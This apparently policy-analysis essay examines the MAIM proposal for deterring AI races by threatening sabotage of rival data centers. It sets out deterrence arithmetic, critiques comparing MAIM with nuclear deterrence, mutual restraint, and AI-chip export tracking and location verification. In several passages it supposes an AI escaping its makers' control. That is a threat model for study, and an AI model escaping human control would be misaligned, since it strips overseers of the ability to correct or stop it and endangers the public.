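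During the Cold War, the superpowers left their cities open to attack but took great care to protect their weapons. They put missiles in hardened silos and submarines, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let the United States use its interceptors to defend a field of missile silos, which it briefly did. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a data center like a city, a valuable asset that its owner leaves exposed as a sign of good faith. If leaders come to see their AI systems as part of their country's defenses, a data center is more like a missile silo, and following Cold War practice would mean protecting it.

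Mazarr makes a related objection, that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction by requiring both sides to be ready to strike first. MAIM's proponents would reply that a data center with a recursion under way is itself the threat, and that protecting it would be like protecting a first strike. Both descriptions can be true of the same data center at different times. Negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not face this difficulty, because a missile interceptor has only one purpose.

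An agreement about data centers would also need to define fortification. Inspectors can count interceptors and large radars, but a thick roof, spare transformers and a second power line protect a data center from storms and accidents as well as from missiles. AP points out that AWS's existing defenses, including guards, fences and cameras, are meant to keep out intruders. After the Gulf attacks, any company building within range of a hostile state has good reason to want more protection than that.

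Third countries were a serious problem for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. During the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators argued over how to allow defenses against shorter-range missiles without also allowing the kind the treaty prohibited. When President George W. Bush took the United States out of the treaty, he cited the need to defend against terrorists and "rogue states". A ban on fortifying data centers would face the same pressure, because sites that Washington and Beijing left open to each other's attacks would also be open to attack by anyone else with a drone.

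A compromise might permit defenses against weak attackers but not against great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues already favor a similar limit for computer security, which they want strong enough to stop terrorists but not a superpower. The idea is feasible in principle, since a roof that stops a small drone won't necessarily stop a large missile. But a modest air defense is easy to enlarge, and each government would have to trust that the other's defenses were meant for someone else.

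### Surviving an attack instead of inviting one

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two analysts at RAND, would take the opposite course in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller are concerned about an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons.

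Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They also hope to deter conflict, but through strength that survives an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the ability to wreck the other side's project.

Mazarr's separate proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, shows what such resilience might involve. Under it, the United States would conceal and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, harden and actively defend them, and keep spare capacity. Washington and Beijing would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Hendrycks and colleagues would discourage almost all of these physical measures.

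Resilience has the advantage of requiring neither an agreed red line nor knowledge of what a rival's chips are computing. The Gulf attacks also offer some support for it, since customers who had backups elsewhere could move, while those who had kept everything in one place lost it permanently.

Dispersal could also be much cheaper than burial. In Epoch AI's hypothetical network of 23 sites, the long-distance links would cost less than one percent as much as the data centers. If the sites were equally sized, losing one halfway through a 120-day run would add less than three days, and losing ten would add about 46. The links could fail, and no developer is known to have trained a frontier model across so many sites. But a state that wanted its project to survive sabotage would probably do better to disperse its chips than to bury them.

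But the change would take time. Delaney notes that the United States would have to spend time, effort and money defending AI projects against attack, and that China might catch up meanwhile. So the threat of sabotage could slow a project even if nobody carried it out and the defenses eventually worked. For a period, both sides could also see fortification under way, but neither would yet be safe. Mazarr's promise of restraint is meant to address that problem, but he admits that promises alone would not overcome the lack of trust.

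A more serious weakness is that resilience protects every project, including one that should be stopped. If a company began a reckless recursion, well-defended, widely dispersed data centers would make it harder for a foreign government to intervene. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures might help against an adversary's new weapons, but data centers that can survive an attack don't protect against an AI that has escaped its makers' control. Hendrycks and colleagues want the sites exposed partly for this reason.

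The choice between the two strategies depends heavily on how suddenly AI's power will grow. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly across fields, through "a thousand incremental steps", and many of its advantages to take years to turn into factories and weapons. In that case, no single project is worth a war, and a country that keeps up and can absorb setbacks is reasonably safe. But if a recursion could produce a decisive lead within months, a government that had chosen resilience could try to stop it only by means it had helped to weaken.

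## Would the threat prevent a race or provoke an attack?

Sabotage that only delays a project could still deter a government from starting it, if the delay made the project not worth the risk. For the threat to work, a government considering a race must conclude that it would probably fail, and the government watching it must be ready to attack a dangerous project without attacking harmless ones. Two short calculations show how hard it is to meet both conditions. They use invented numbers, since nobody can measure the value of superintelligence, but they show which beliefs matter most.

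### The government that might race

Let G be what a government would gain by finishing first, I what it has to invest, and q the chance that a rival stops it. D is any further punishment that comes with failure, such as sanctions. If holding back is worth zero, the government races when

(1 − q)G > I + qD

The left side is the gain multiplied by the chance of getting it. The right side is the investment, which the government pays whatever happens, plus the expected punishment. Rearranging gives the value of q above which it would hold back:

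q = (G − I) ÷ (G + D)

| Gain (G) | Investment (I) | Further punishment (D) | Holds back if the chance of failure is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 30% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

In the first row, the prize is worth ten times the investment, and sabotage does nothing except end the project. The rival would need a better than 90% chance of stopping the project to deter the government from racing. If the government had already paid for its data centers, it would no longer count that investment as a reason to hold back, and it would race unless failure were certain.

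*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written by three RAND analysts and published in the same month as the MAIM proposal, objects that halting a program "would entail essentially the same costs" as losing it to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage. The reasoning is that a government would certainly lose its project by giving it up but might still finish if it pressed on.

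The objection works well for the mildest kinds of sabotage, which governments would be most willing to carry out but which deter least. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer loses little besides the run, so D is close to zero. The objection is weaker for a missile strike, because a company that drops its plans for a recursion keeps its chips and can go on selling AI services, while a company whose campus burns down loses those too. That extra loss belongs in D, and it would be enormous for something like the $30 billion site that Iran threatened.

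Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that is determined to race. If other states make clear that they object most to an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose a less dangerous method. Suppose a recursion would be worth 1,000, while slower research that keeps people in charge would be worth 400 and face only a 10% chance of being stopped by sabotage. Each costs 100. The slower route is then worth 0.9 × 400 − 100 = 260, which makes it the better choice once the chance of sabotage stopping a recursion exceeds 64%. Making the rival give up AI altogether would take a 90% chance, so a threat too weak to do that might still change how the rival does the research.

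Graded steps could also slow the rival down. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the rival to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, even if nobody attacks them, leaving less for research. In the table, raising the rival's investment from 100 to 300 lowers the chance of failure needed to deter it from 90% to 70%. But spending on protection also makes failure less likely, so the rival may be no easier to deter. Getting it to change its methods looks more achievable, as long as other states can tell a recursion from slower research, which they can hardly do from outside.

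### What the prize is worth depends on beliefs

A government has another reason to race if it expects its rival to win should it hold back, because G then includes the defeat it would avoid. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice facing the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the incentives lead to mutual sabotage, the dominant equilibrium.

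The author then added repeated rounds of play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that follow from an AI breakthrough. Each addition made the competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because the threat of punishing a betrayal in a later round usually helps players cooperate. Perhaps a decisive breakthrough removes that incentive, since the winner has no later round to fear. The model supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that states will drift toward sabotaging each other, but it gives less support to their hope that the result would be calm.

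Fear of losing control of the AI has the opposite effect. In another RAND model, governments weigh the advantage of moving first against dangers that include an uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the hands of non-experts, and war between great powers. Suppose success is worth 1,000, but the project has a 20% chance of escaping its makers' control, which would mean a loss of 3,000. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200, as in the last row of the table, and a 50% chance of failure is enough to deter the government. Persuading leaders that their own project is dangerous could deter them as much as a large improvement in the ability to sabotage it.

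### The government that is watching

The watching government has to decide whether to attack before it knows what the project will produce. Let s be the chance that its strike would work, p the probability that the threat is real, L the loss it would avert, and K the cost of escalation, meaning the expected harm from whatever the other side does in return. It strikes if

s × p × L > K

Suppose the strike has a 60% chance of working, the harm from escalation would be 20, and the loss would be 100. The government strikes if 0.6 × p × 100 is more than 20, so p must be above 33%. If its leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence and put the loss at 1,000, they would strike if p was above 3.3%, or one chance in thirty, and a government that attacked at that threshold would be wrong 29 times out of 30.

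The evidence is the same in both cases, but the frightened government's leaders have more to lose, so a weaker suspicion is enough for them to act. In the earlier example of a country with 600 large data centers, about 30% of the alarms from a fairly good test were correct. That is just below the cautious government's threshold and about nine times the frightened government's. The frightened government might not even wait for an alarm, because the example assumed that 5% of all the sites were dangerous, which is already above its threshold.

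The cost of escalation may grow with the stakes, though. A missile attack on a nuclear power could cost the attacker its own cities.

| Loss averted (L) | Cost of escalation (K) | Strikes if the probability of a real threat is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 700 | Never, even if the threat is certain |

If both figures rise tenfold, the government needs as much evidence as it did at the start. Weak evidence is therefore most dangerous when leaders expect little harm from attacking. If they expected almost no retaliation for a cyberattack and put the harm at 2, they would launch it on a 1% suspicion, even with only a 20% chance of success.

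MAIM's own safety measures, building data centers far from cities and agreeing on an escalation ladder, would lower K by making an attack less likely to start a war. In the second row of the table, halving K to 10 would lower the threshold from 3.3% to 1.7%. Each mistaken attack would do less harm, but governments would have reason to attack more often, including by mistake. The measures would still be worthwhile if the harm from each attack fell faster than the number of attacks rose, but there is no evidence yet on whether it would.

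### Whether the government can afford to wait

The calculation so far has compared only attacking immediately with not attacking, but a government could also spend a month investigating. Suppose p is 10%, L is 1,000, K is 20, and an attack today has a 60% chance of success. Attacking now is worth 0.6 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = 40. If a month's investigation would establish whether the threat was real, but the chance of a successful attack fell to 50% in the meantime, waiting would be worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 20) = 48. The government should therefore wait, and there is a 90% chance it would find no reason to attack.

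But if the chance of success would fall to 30% during that month, waiting would be worth only 28, and the government should attack at once. A government that is confident it could still disable a project next month can check its suspicions before attacking. This is a better argument for leaving data centers exposed than the comparison with Cold War treaties.

Rehman and colleagues doubt that governments would have such confidence. As Mazarr explains in his later essay, a state that completed its superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack. A rival government would know that its chance of a successful strike might suddenly fall to zero, but not when. Rehman and colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

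Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said this concern had grown over time. Players do not have to live with the consequences of a war, so they are probably more willing to start one than a real cabinet would be. Still, the game is evidence that people given this problem can come to consider an attack within a few hours.

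### Is the race or the threat to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race itself for any instability, just as they blame it for the poor visibility Arnold describes. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

They also reject a charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They say this mistakes self-defense for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one that has upset the balance of power.

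The reply is right that MAIM does not determine how large a loss leaders fear, but a strategy can change how they respond to that fear. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage, until governments have little difficulty justifying it at home and abroad. That would reduce the drawbacks of attacking in the calculation. The claim of self-defense also depends on the threat being real, so it would fail if a government wrecked a rival's cloud service by mistake, even if its fear was sincere.

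The two calculations also show how the threat could both fail to prevent a race and provoke an attack. If a strike has a 60% chance of working, even a rival that always attacked would stop a project only 60% of the time. A government facing the odds in the first row of the first table would go ahead, because it would hold back only if the chance of being stopped were above 90%. The rival, with 1,000 to lose, would then attack.

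Higher stakes make this outcome more likely, since they usually raise both one side's gain and the other's feared loss. The racing government in this example would hold back only if the further punishment exceeded 500, half the value of the prize. MAIM relies mostly on denial, but unless sabotage is close to certain to work, it may also need to threaten considerable punishment. That threat would bring back the danger of a wider war, which the preference for denial was meant to avoid.

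### Seven contrasts with nuclear deterrence

Much of the criticism compares MAIM with mutual assured destruction. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that most of them are either missing or uncertain in the case of AI. The table's last column covers whether MAIM needs each feature, given what its defenders have said.

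| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The problem with AI | Does MAIM need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The launch of a weapon is a clear red line | Progress comes in small steps | Partly. An uncertain line can deter, but it makes mistakes more likely |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Projects can be hidden, and their abilities are hard to judge | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-run attack could imitate another country's methods | Not for deterrence, but the victim might retaliate against the wrong country |
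| Enough weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI | No. The watching state has to act before the project succeeds |
| Retaliation would almost certainly cause devastation | Sabotage might fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Yes, since a threat likely to fail deters little |
| Weapons don't launch themselves | An AI might escape human control | No. This is one of the reasons for sabotage |
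| Both sides understand all this | Few leaders think in these terms | Yes |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. Their reply holds up on retaliation but is incomplete on attribution. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. If Russia did so and the United States blamed China, the sabotage might still slow the race while causing a conflict between two countries that had not attacked each other.

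Hendrycks and Khoja also say that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though its assumptions have not fully held, so a theory need not be perfect to work. That is a fair reason not to treat the seven features as a checklist. But MAIM itself requires three of them (visibility, a high chance of success and mutual understanding), regardless of the comparison with nuclear deterrence, so the criticism still holds for those three.

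### A threat against the saboteur

According to Wildeford and Delaney, the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility is that states can deter sabotage too. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data center would have to take that seriously, and might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that a vague threat can deter. If they are right, the warning should also deter China from sabotaging American AI.

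Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its data centers, and making it hard for outsiders to judge how far its AI had come. They call this strategy risky, but say it would keep a decisive American victory possible and is not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. In the calculation, the strategy would raise K and lower both s and p. If K exceeded 600, a government with 1,000 to lose and a 60% chance of success would never strike.

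But the promise of massive retaliation is also hard to believe. An American president would have to persuade Beijing that he would risk nuclear war over a damaged data center, or over a training run that failed for reasons his engineers couldn't explain. Governments already launch cyberattacks on each other without starting wars. The criticism is therefore much stronger against missile strikes than against covert sabotage.

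Wildeford and Delaney also suggest that China could steal a leading model instead of destroying the data center. In a comment on their article, a reader defending the MAIM paper counted theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less provocative than a missile and might remove much of the reason for using one. Theft would not help if the danger is an AI that escapes control, because the thief would have a copy of the same dangerous system. Even with a stolen model, China might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

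### Delaney's odds

The case for MAIM mixes a prediction about what states will do with advice about what they should do. In December 2025, Delaney reviewed the debate and separated the two. He reduced the prediction to three claims and estimated how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones were true. He took the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

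1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. (about 70%)
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. (about 60%)
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (about 60%)

Multiplying Delaney's three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months. He does not calculate the chances of the other outcomes, but they follow from his figures.

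| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China does so, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | about 17% |
| China does so, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | about 25% |

The third outcome is the worrying one. On these figures, if China attacks effectively, there is a 40% chance that the United States carries on regardless. That would not necessarily lead to a world war, but it is the outcome most likely to do so.

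These probabilities are one analyst's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points increases the 25% to 39%, and lowering each by ten reduces it to 15%. The definition also excludes MAIM's best outcome, in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack and China never needs to launch one. The second claim would then be false even though deterrence had worked. Delaney recognizes this possibility when he says that the best American strategy might be not to race, or at least not visibly. The 25% is therefore better read as the chance that MAIM works after an attack than as the chance that it works at all.

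Delaney's reasons are more useful than his numbers. He thinks China might doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, since even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power completely and might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If China did expect it to be decisive, American promises would be hard to trust, because the usual international pressures would no longer apply to a dominant United States. A partial remedy would be to forbid the AI, in its governing instructions, from helping to overthrow foreign governments. An attack on American soil seems outlandish in peacetime but would seem less so if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

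Delaney is fairly hopeful about the American response because the public would rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world. China could make it easier for the United States to back down by slowing its own AI work too. But if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States to escalate. Domestic politics could also spoil a settlement that served both countries, because opponents would call it a surrender to blackmail.

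Delaney also considers whether governments should want MAIM, comparing a war, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how valuable a future shared with China would be, and how much extra time would help with alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its makers intend.

A simple example shows how much the choice depends on the difficulty of alignment. It values a nuclear war at 0, a safe future led by the United States at 1, and a safe shared future at 0.8. If a slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, the slowdown would be worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the race would be worth 0.5. MAIM would then be the better choice only if its risk of leading to war was below about 11%. If the slowdown would raise the chance from 20% to 60%, MAIM would be better at any risk of war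 below about 58%. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about sabotage and still disagree about MAIM because they differ on how hard alignment is.

### An American plan and a Chinese reply

Most of this debate has been among Americans imagining what China would do. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, wrote about the reverse case in August 2026. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one alone has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

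He recommends that American officials use a simulated crisis to rehearse when and how they would block a Chinese AGI project. He also wants them to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. His other proposals include better ways to track what goes into AGI and diplomatic channels for discussing it with China.

News reports concentrated on the military options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the report as a proposal for bombing, though the passages it quotes are more careful. Stokes suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and ranks missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous and escalatory option. His order is similar to the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but he treats sabotage as something the United States might do to preserve its lead, whereas under MAIM both countries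 would accept the same limit.

The report also gives reasons to doubt that an attack would be worthwhile. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If he is right, a strike would prevent a smaller loss than MAIM's proponents fear, and a government should need much stronger evidence before launching one.

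The reaction in China was hostile. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that such ideas could pass from research institutes into American policy, and that the global digital order would collapse if any country could regard another's supercomputers or power grids as a "strategic threat". It said that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" but did not say how.

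This is one newspaper's opinion, not a statement of policy, and Chinese planners may privately consider attacks on American data centers that their newspapers would never discuss. Still, the article treats a data center as a civilian asset that nobody may attack, and it describes American planning as aggression. MAIM depends on both governments seeing limited sabotage as a warning about a particular project, but a Chinese official who shared the newspaper's view would see it as the start of a war.

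China may also not fear superintelligence enough to make the threat that MAIM relies on. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that more of China's influential figures doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. These views make an early Chinese attack less likely, but they also weaken MAIM, because an American company would have little to fear from a government that did not think its project mattered. If Beijing suddenly changed its mind after a startling American result, it might have to act with no agreed red line and little time to ask questions.

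### Mutual restraint

Mazarr wants to replace the threat of attack with a promise not to attack. His Resilient Equilibrium has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally commit themselves not to strike at each other's AI progress, and would cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects, on misuse of AI, and on systems that escape control.
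- It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.
- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society more resilient, so that no attacker could expect to get away with an attack.

He considers the last element the most important. He wants an equivalent of the secure second strike, which he regards as the true source of nuclear peace. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy has a similar purpose.

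Mazarr's plan follows from his view that AI's power will arrive gradually and unevenly. He expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as a homemade pathogen or an attack on a power grid, and few of them would come from a great power. Bombing a Chinese data center would not prevent them. He thinks G and L in the two calculations are both much smaller than MAIM's proponents believe. If the loss is 100 instead of 1,000, a government needs a 33% probability of a real threat before it attacks, instead of 3.3%. Resilience would reduce the loss further, and with better intelligence, fewer governments would act on a guess.

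If a country broke a promise not to attack by launching a missile, everyone would know at once, which gives that promise a practical advantage over a promise not to build superintelligence. Covert sabotage would be harder to detect. The victim might never learn why its training run had failed, and neither side could be sure that the other had stopped trying.

Restraint also removes the deterrent for a government that wants to race. If nobody would interfere, q is zero, and the government goes ahead whenever the gain is larger than the investment. Mazarr answers that no single project could bring dominance, so a race offers no gain that large. He accepts that this could change if one profound threshold appeared and forced a country to confront possible strategic defeat. Each side would then most need the other to keep its promise of restraint, but that promise would also be under the greatest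 strain.

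## How could states keep track of AI chips?

Governments would know more about each other's AI projects if they could account for the hardware, whether they threaten those projects or promise to leave them alone. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to monitor shipments of high-end AI chips, track inventories, check locations, and make sure that owners scrap their old chips. They class checking locations as a tame technical problem that an update to a chip's firmware (its built-in software) could solve. They expect it to be harder to enforce export controls, report suspicious shipments to allies, and verify disposal.

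The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. BIS can find out who bought a chip from an American exporter. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (AI Frontiers) that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where the chip goes after that.

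### From the factory to the scrapyard

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 5,000 AI chips. The manufacturer records each serial number, and the exporter applies for a license. Officials can then catch a blacklisted buyer or an order much larger than the buyer's business would explain. Licensing already exists, but it often fails when the buyer's papers are in order and the buyer is acting for somebody else. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. A register would have to start at the factory, because a register of American exports would have missed chips that went straight from Taiwan to a front company.

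Two years later, the Malaysian company sells some of its chips. Under a system of recorded transfers, the buyer and seller would both report the serial numbers, as they do when a car changes hands. If a chip later turned up in the wrong place, officials would know who was last responsible for it. The United States keeps no running register of such transfers. In late 2026, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Shanghai. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed the servers had originally gone to an unnamed Malaysian customer. A transfer record would have shown whether that customer ever reported selling them.

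A site check, which BIS and Nvidia both already carry out, compares the register with the chips in the building. The inspector can look for a random sample instead of all 5,000 chips. If a tenth of the chips are gone, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only one in a hundred is gone, the same sample has a 26% chance, and the inspector would need to look for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing. Site checks are therefore much better at catching the sale of a whole hall of servers than the sale of a few chips at a time.

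Site checks also require staff. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald reported for CNAS in 2023 that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, although agents based in the United States also traveled abroad to do checks. An officer who checked two sites a week would cover about 100 a year. In a region with 400 sites, each would get a visit every four years, by which time its chips might be close to retirement. Five officers would reduce the gap to about ten months, which is still long enough to move a few racks between visits.

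A tamper-evident camera could monitor the racks between inspections. Its seals and digitally signed pictures would show whether anyone had opened it or replaced its footage. International inspectors have long used such cameras at nuclear sites, but they have only been proposed for AI chips. A camera would detect equipment leaving the hall, but it couldn't read the serial numbers inside a closed rack. The owner also might not want outsiders filming the premises.

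Finally, the chip wears out or becomes too expensive to run. A dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. If 5% of the company's chips failed each year, it could plausibly write off 250, enough to fill three of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. Under verified disposal, an inspector would detect this by matching the serial numbers and watching the chips being destroyed, much as international inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons. Companies already sell certified destruction of disk drives, but governments do not yet require it for AI chips.

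### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts infer the number from fragmentary evidence such as court cases and dealers' offers. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cites a later estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, which she equates to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Both central figures are large enough to matter, but the 2024 range is too wide to show whether enforcement had improved by half.

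Nvidia says smuggling is trivial. After the security firm Lava found signs of restricted chips in China in October 2026, Nvidia said the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Court cases are a poor measure of smuggling because they cover only the smugglers investigators have caught.

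Several of those cases are large. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips with falsified shipping papers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) identifies one of them as a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. A broker has since pleaded guilty in New York in what appears to be the same case, which The Vanguard USA values at $2.5 billion. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), American authorities arrested a man on 1 October on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents for Malaysia and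 Singapore.

Several of these cases involve Southeast Asia, but it isn't the only route. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found Chinese universities acquiring restricted chips. Chinese buyers can get chips legally, too, if the US approves the sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, almost twice the estimated number smuggled in two years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since halted shipments of its H200. The chip models differ, so the comparison is rough, but licensing decisions can matter as much as enforcement.

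### How location verification works

A remote check of chips' location could reveal that they are in China when their shipping papers list Malaysia. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a legal study of chip tracking, sorts the methods into three groups: the device can report its own position, or an observer can either infer it from the layout of the network or measure the delay in a signal. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds measuring delay the most promising.

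Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

Maximum distance in km = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t, where t is the round trip in milliseconds

Suppose the chip is registered at a data center in southern Malaysia and the landmark is just across the water in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away.

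| Round trip | The chip is at most | Could it be in Hong Kong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 100 km away | No |
| 3 ms | 300 km away | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km away | No |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km away | Just possibly |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km away | Yes, and so could a chip next door on a slow network |

The delay in a chip's reply sets a maximum distance to the chip, because many things can slow the reply but nothing can make it travel faster than light. Cables take detours, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip takes time to prepare its answer. A 3 ms reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, while a 60 ms reply could come from a nearby chip or a distant one. Officials would repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which includes the least extra delay.

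The figure of 200 km per millisecond also applies only to fiber. Radio signals travel about 300 km in a millisecond, so a limit that holds for any kind of link would be 150t. A 3 ms reply would then put the chip within 450 km, which still rules out Hong Kong by a wide margin.

More landmarks narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 km from Singapore, gets a reply in 2 ms, the chip must be within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur as well as within 300 km of Singapore. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the reply time. This accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in, so an inspector would still have to visit.

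The calculation assumes that the landmark is where it should be and that its operator reports the times honestly, so officials need to trust whoever runs it, and several operators are safer than one. They also need proof that the answer came from the registered chip and not from another machine near the landmark. Modern GPUs can provide this by signing a fresh random number with a secret key stored on the chip, which identifies the chip and shows that it replied just now. Erich Grunewald's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in Transformer, explains the method and says that developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100.

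An internet address is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a timed reply from a landmark. Using monitoring software, the company Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses that databases assign to China. Lava warned that the owner could have been routing traffic through China while the chips were somewhere else, so the finding didn't establish that anyone had broken the law. A signed, timed reply from a landmark in China could have put an upper limit on the chips' distance from it.

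A missing reply to a location check is harder to interpret than a slow one. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 chips held by honest owners fail to answer in a given week because of maintenance or network faults. Those 1,000 chips would be far too many to investigate one by one, so officials would do better to look for patterns, such as 500 of one customer's chips that stop answering at the same time and never resume. Such patterns would help a small staff decide where to send inspectors.

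### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that could do some of this tracking. In December 2025 it announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for customers to monitor the power use, temperature and faults of their GPUs. People familiar with the work told Reuters that the software could also use signal delay to indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

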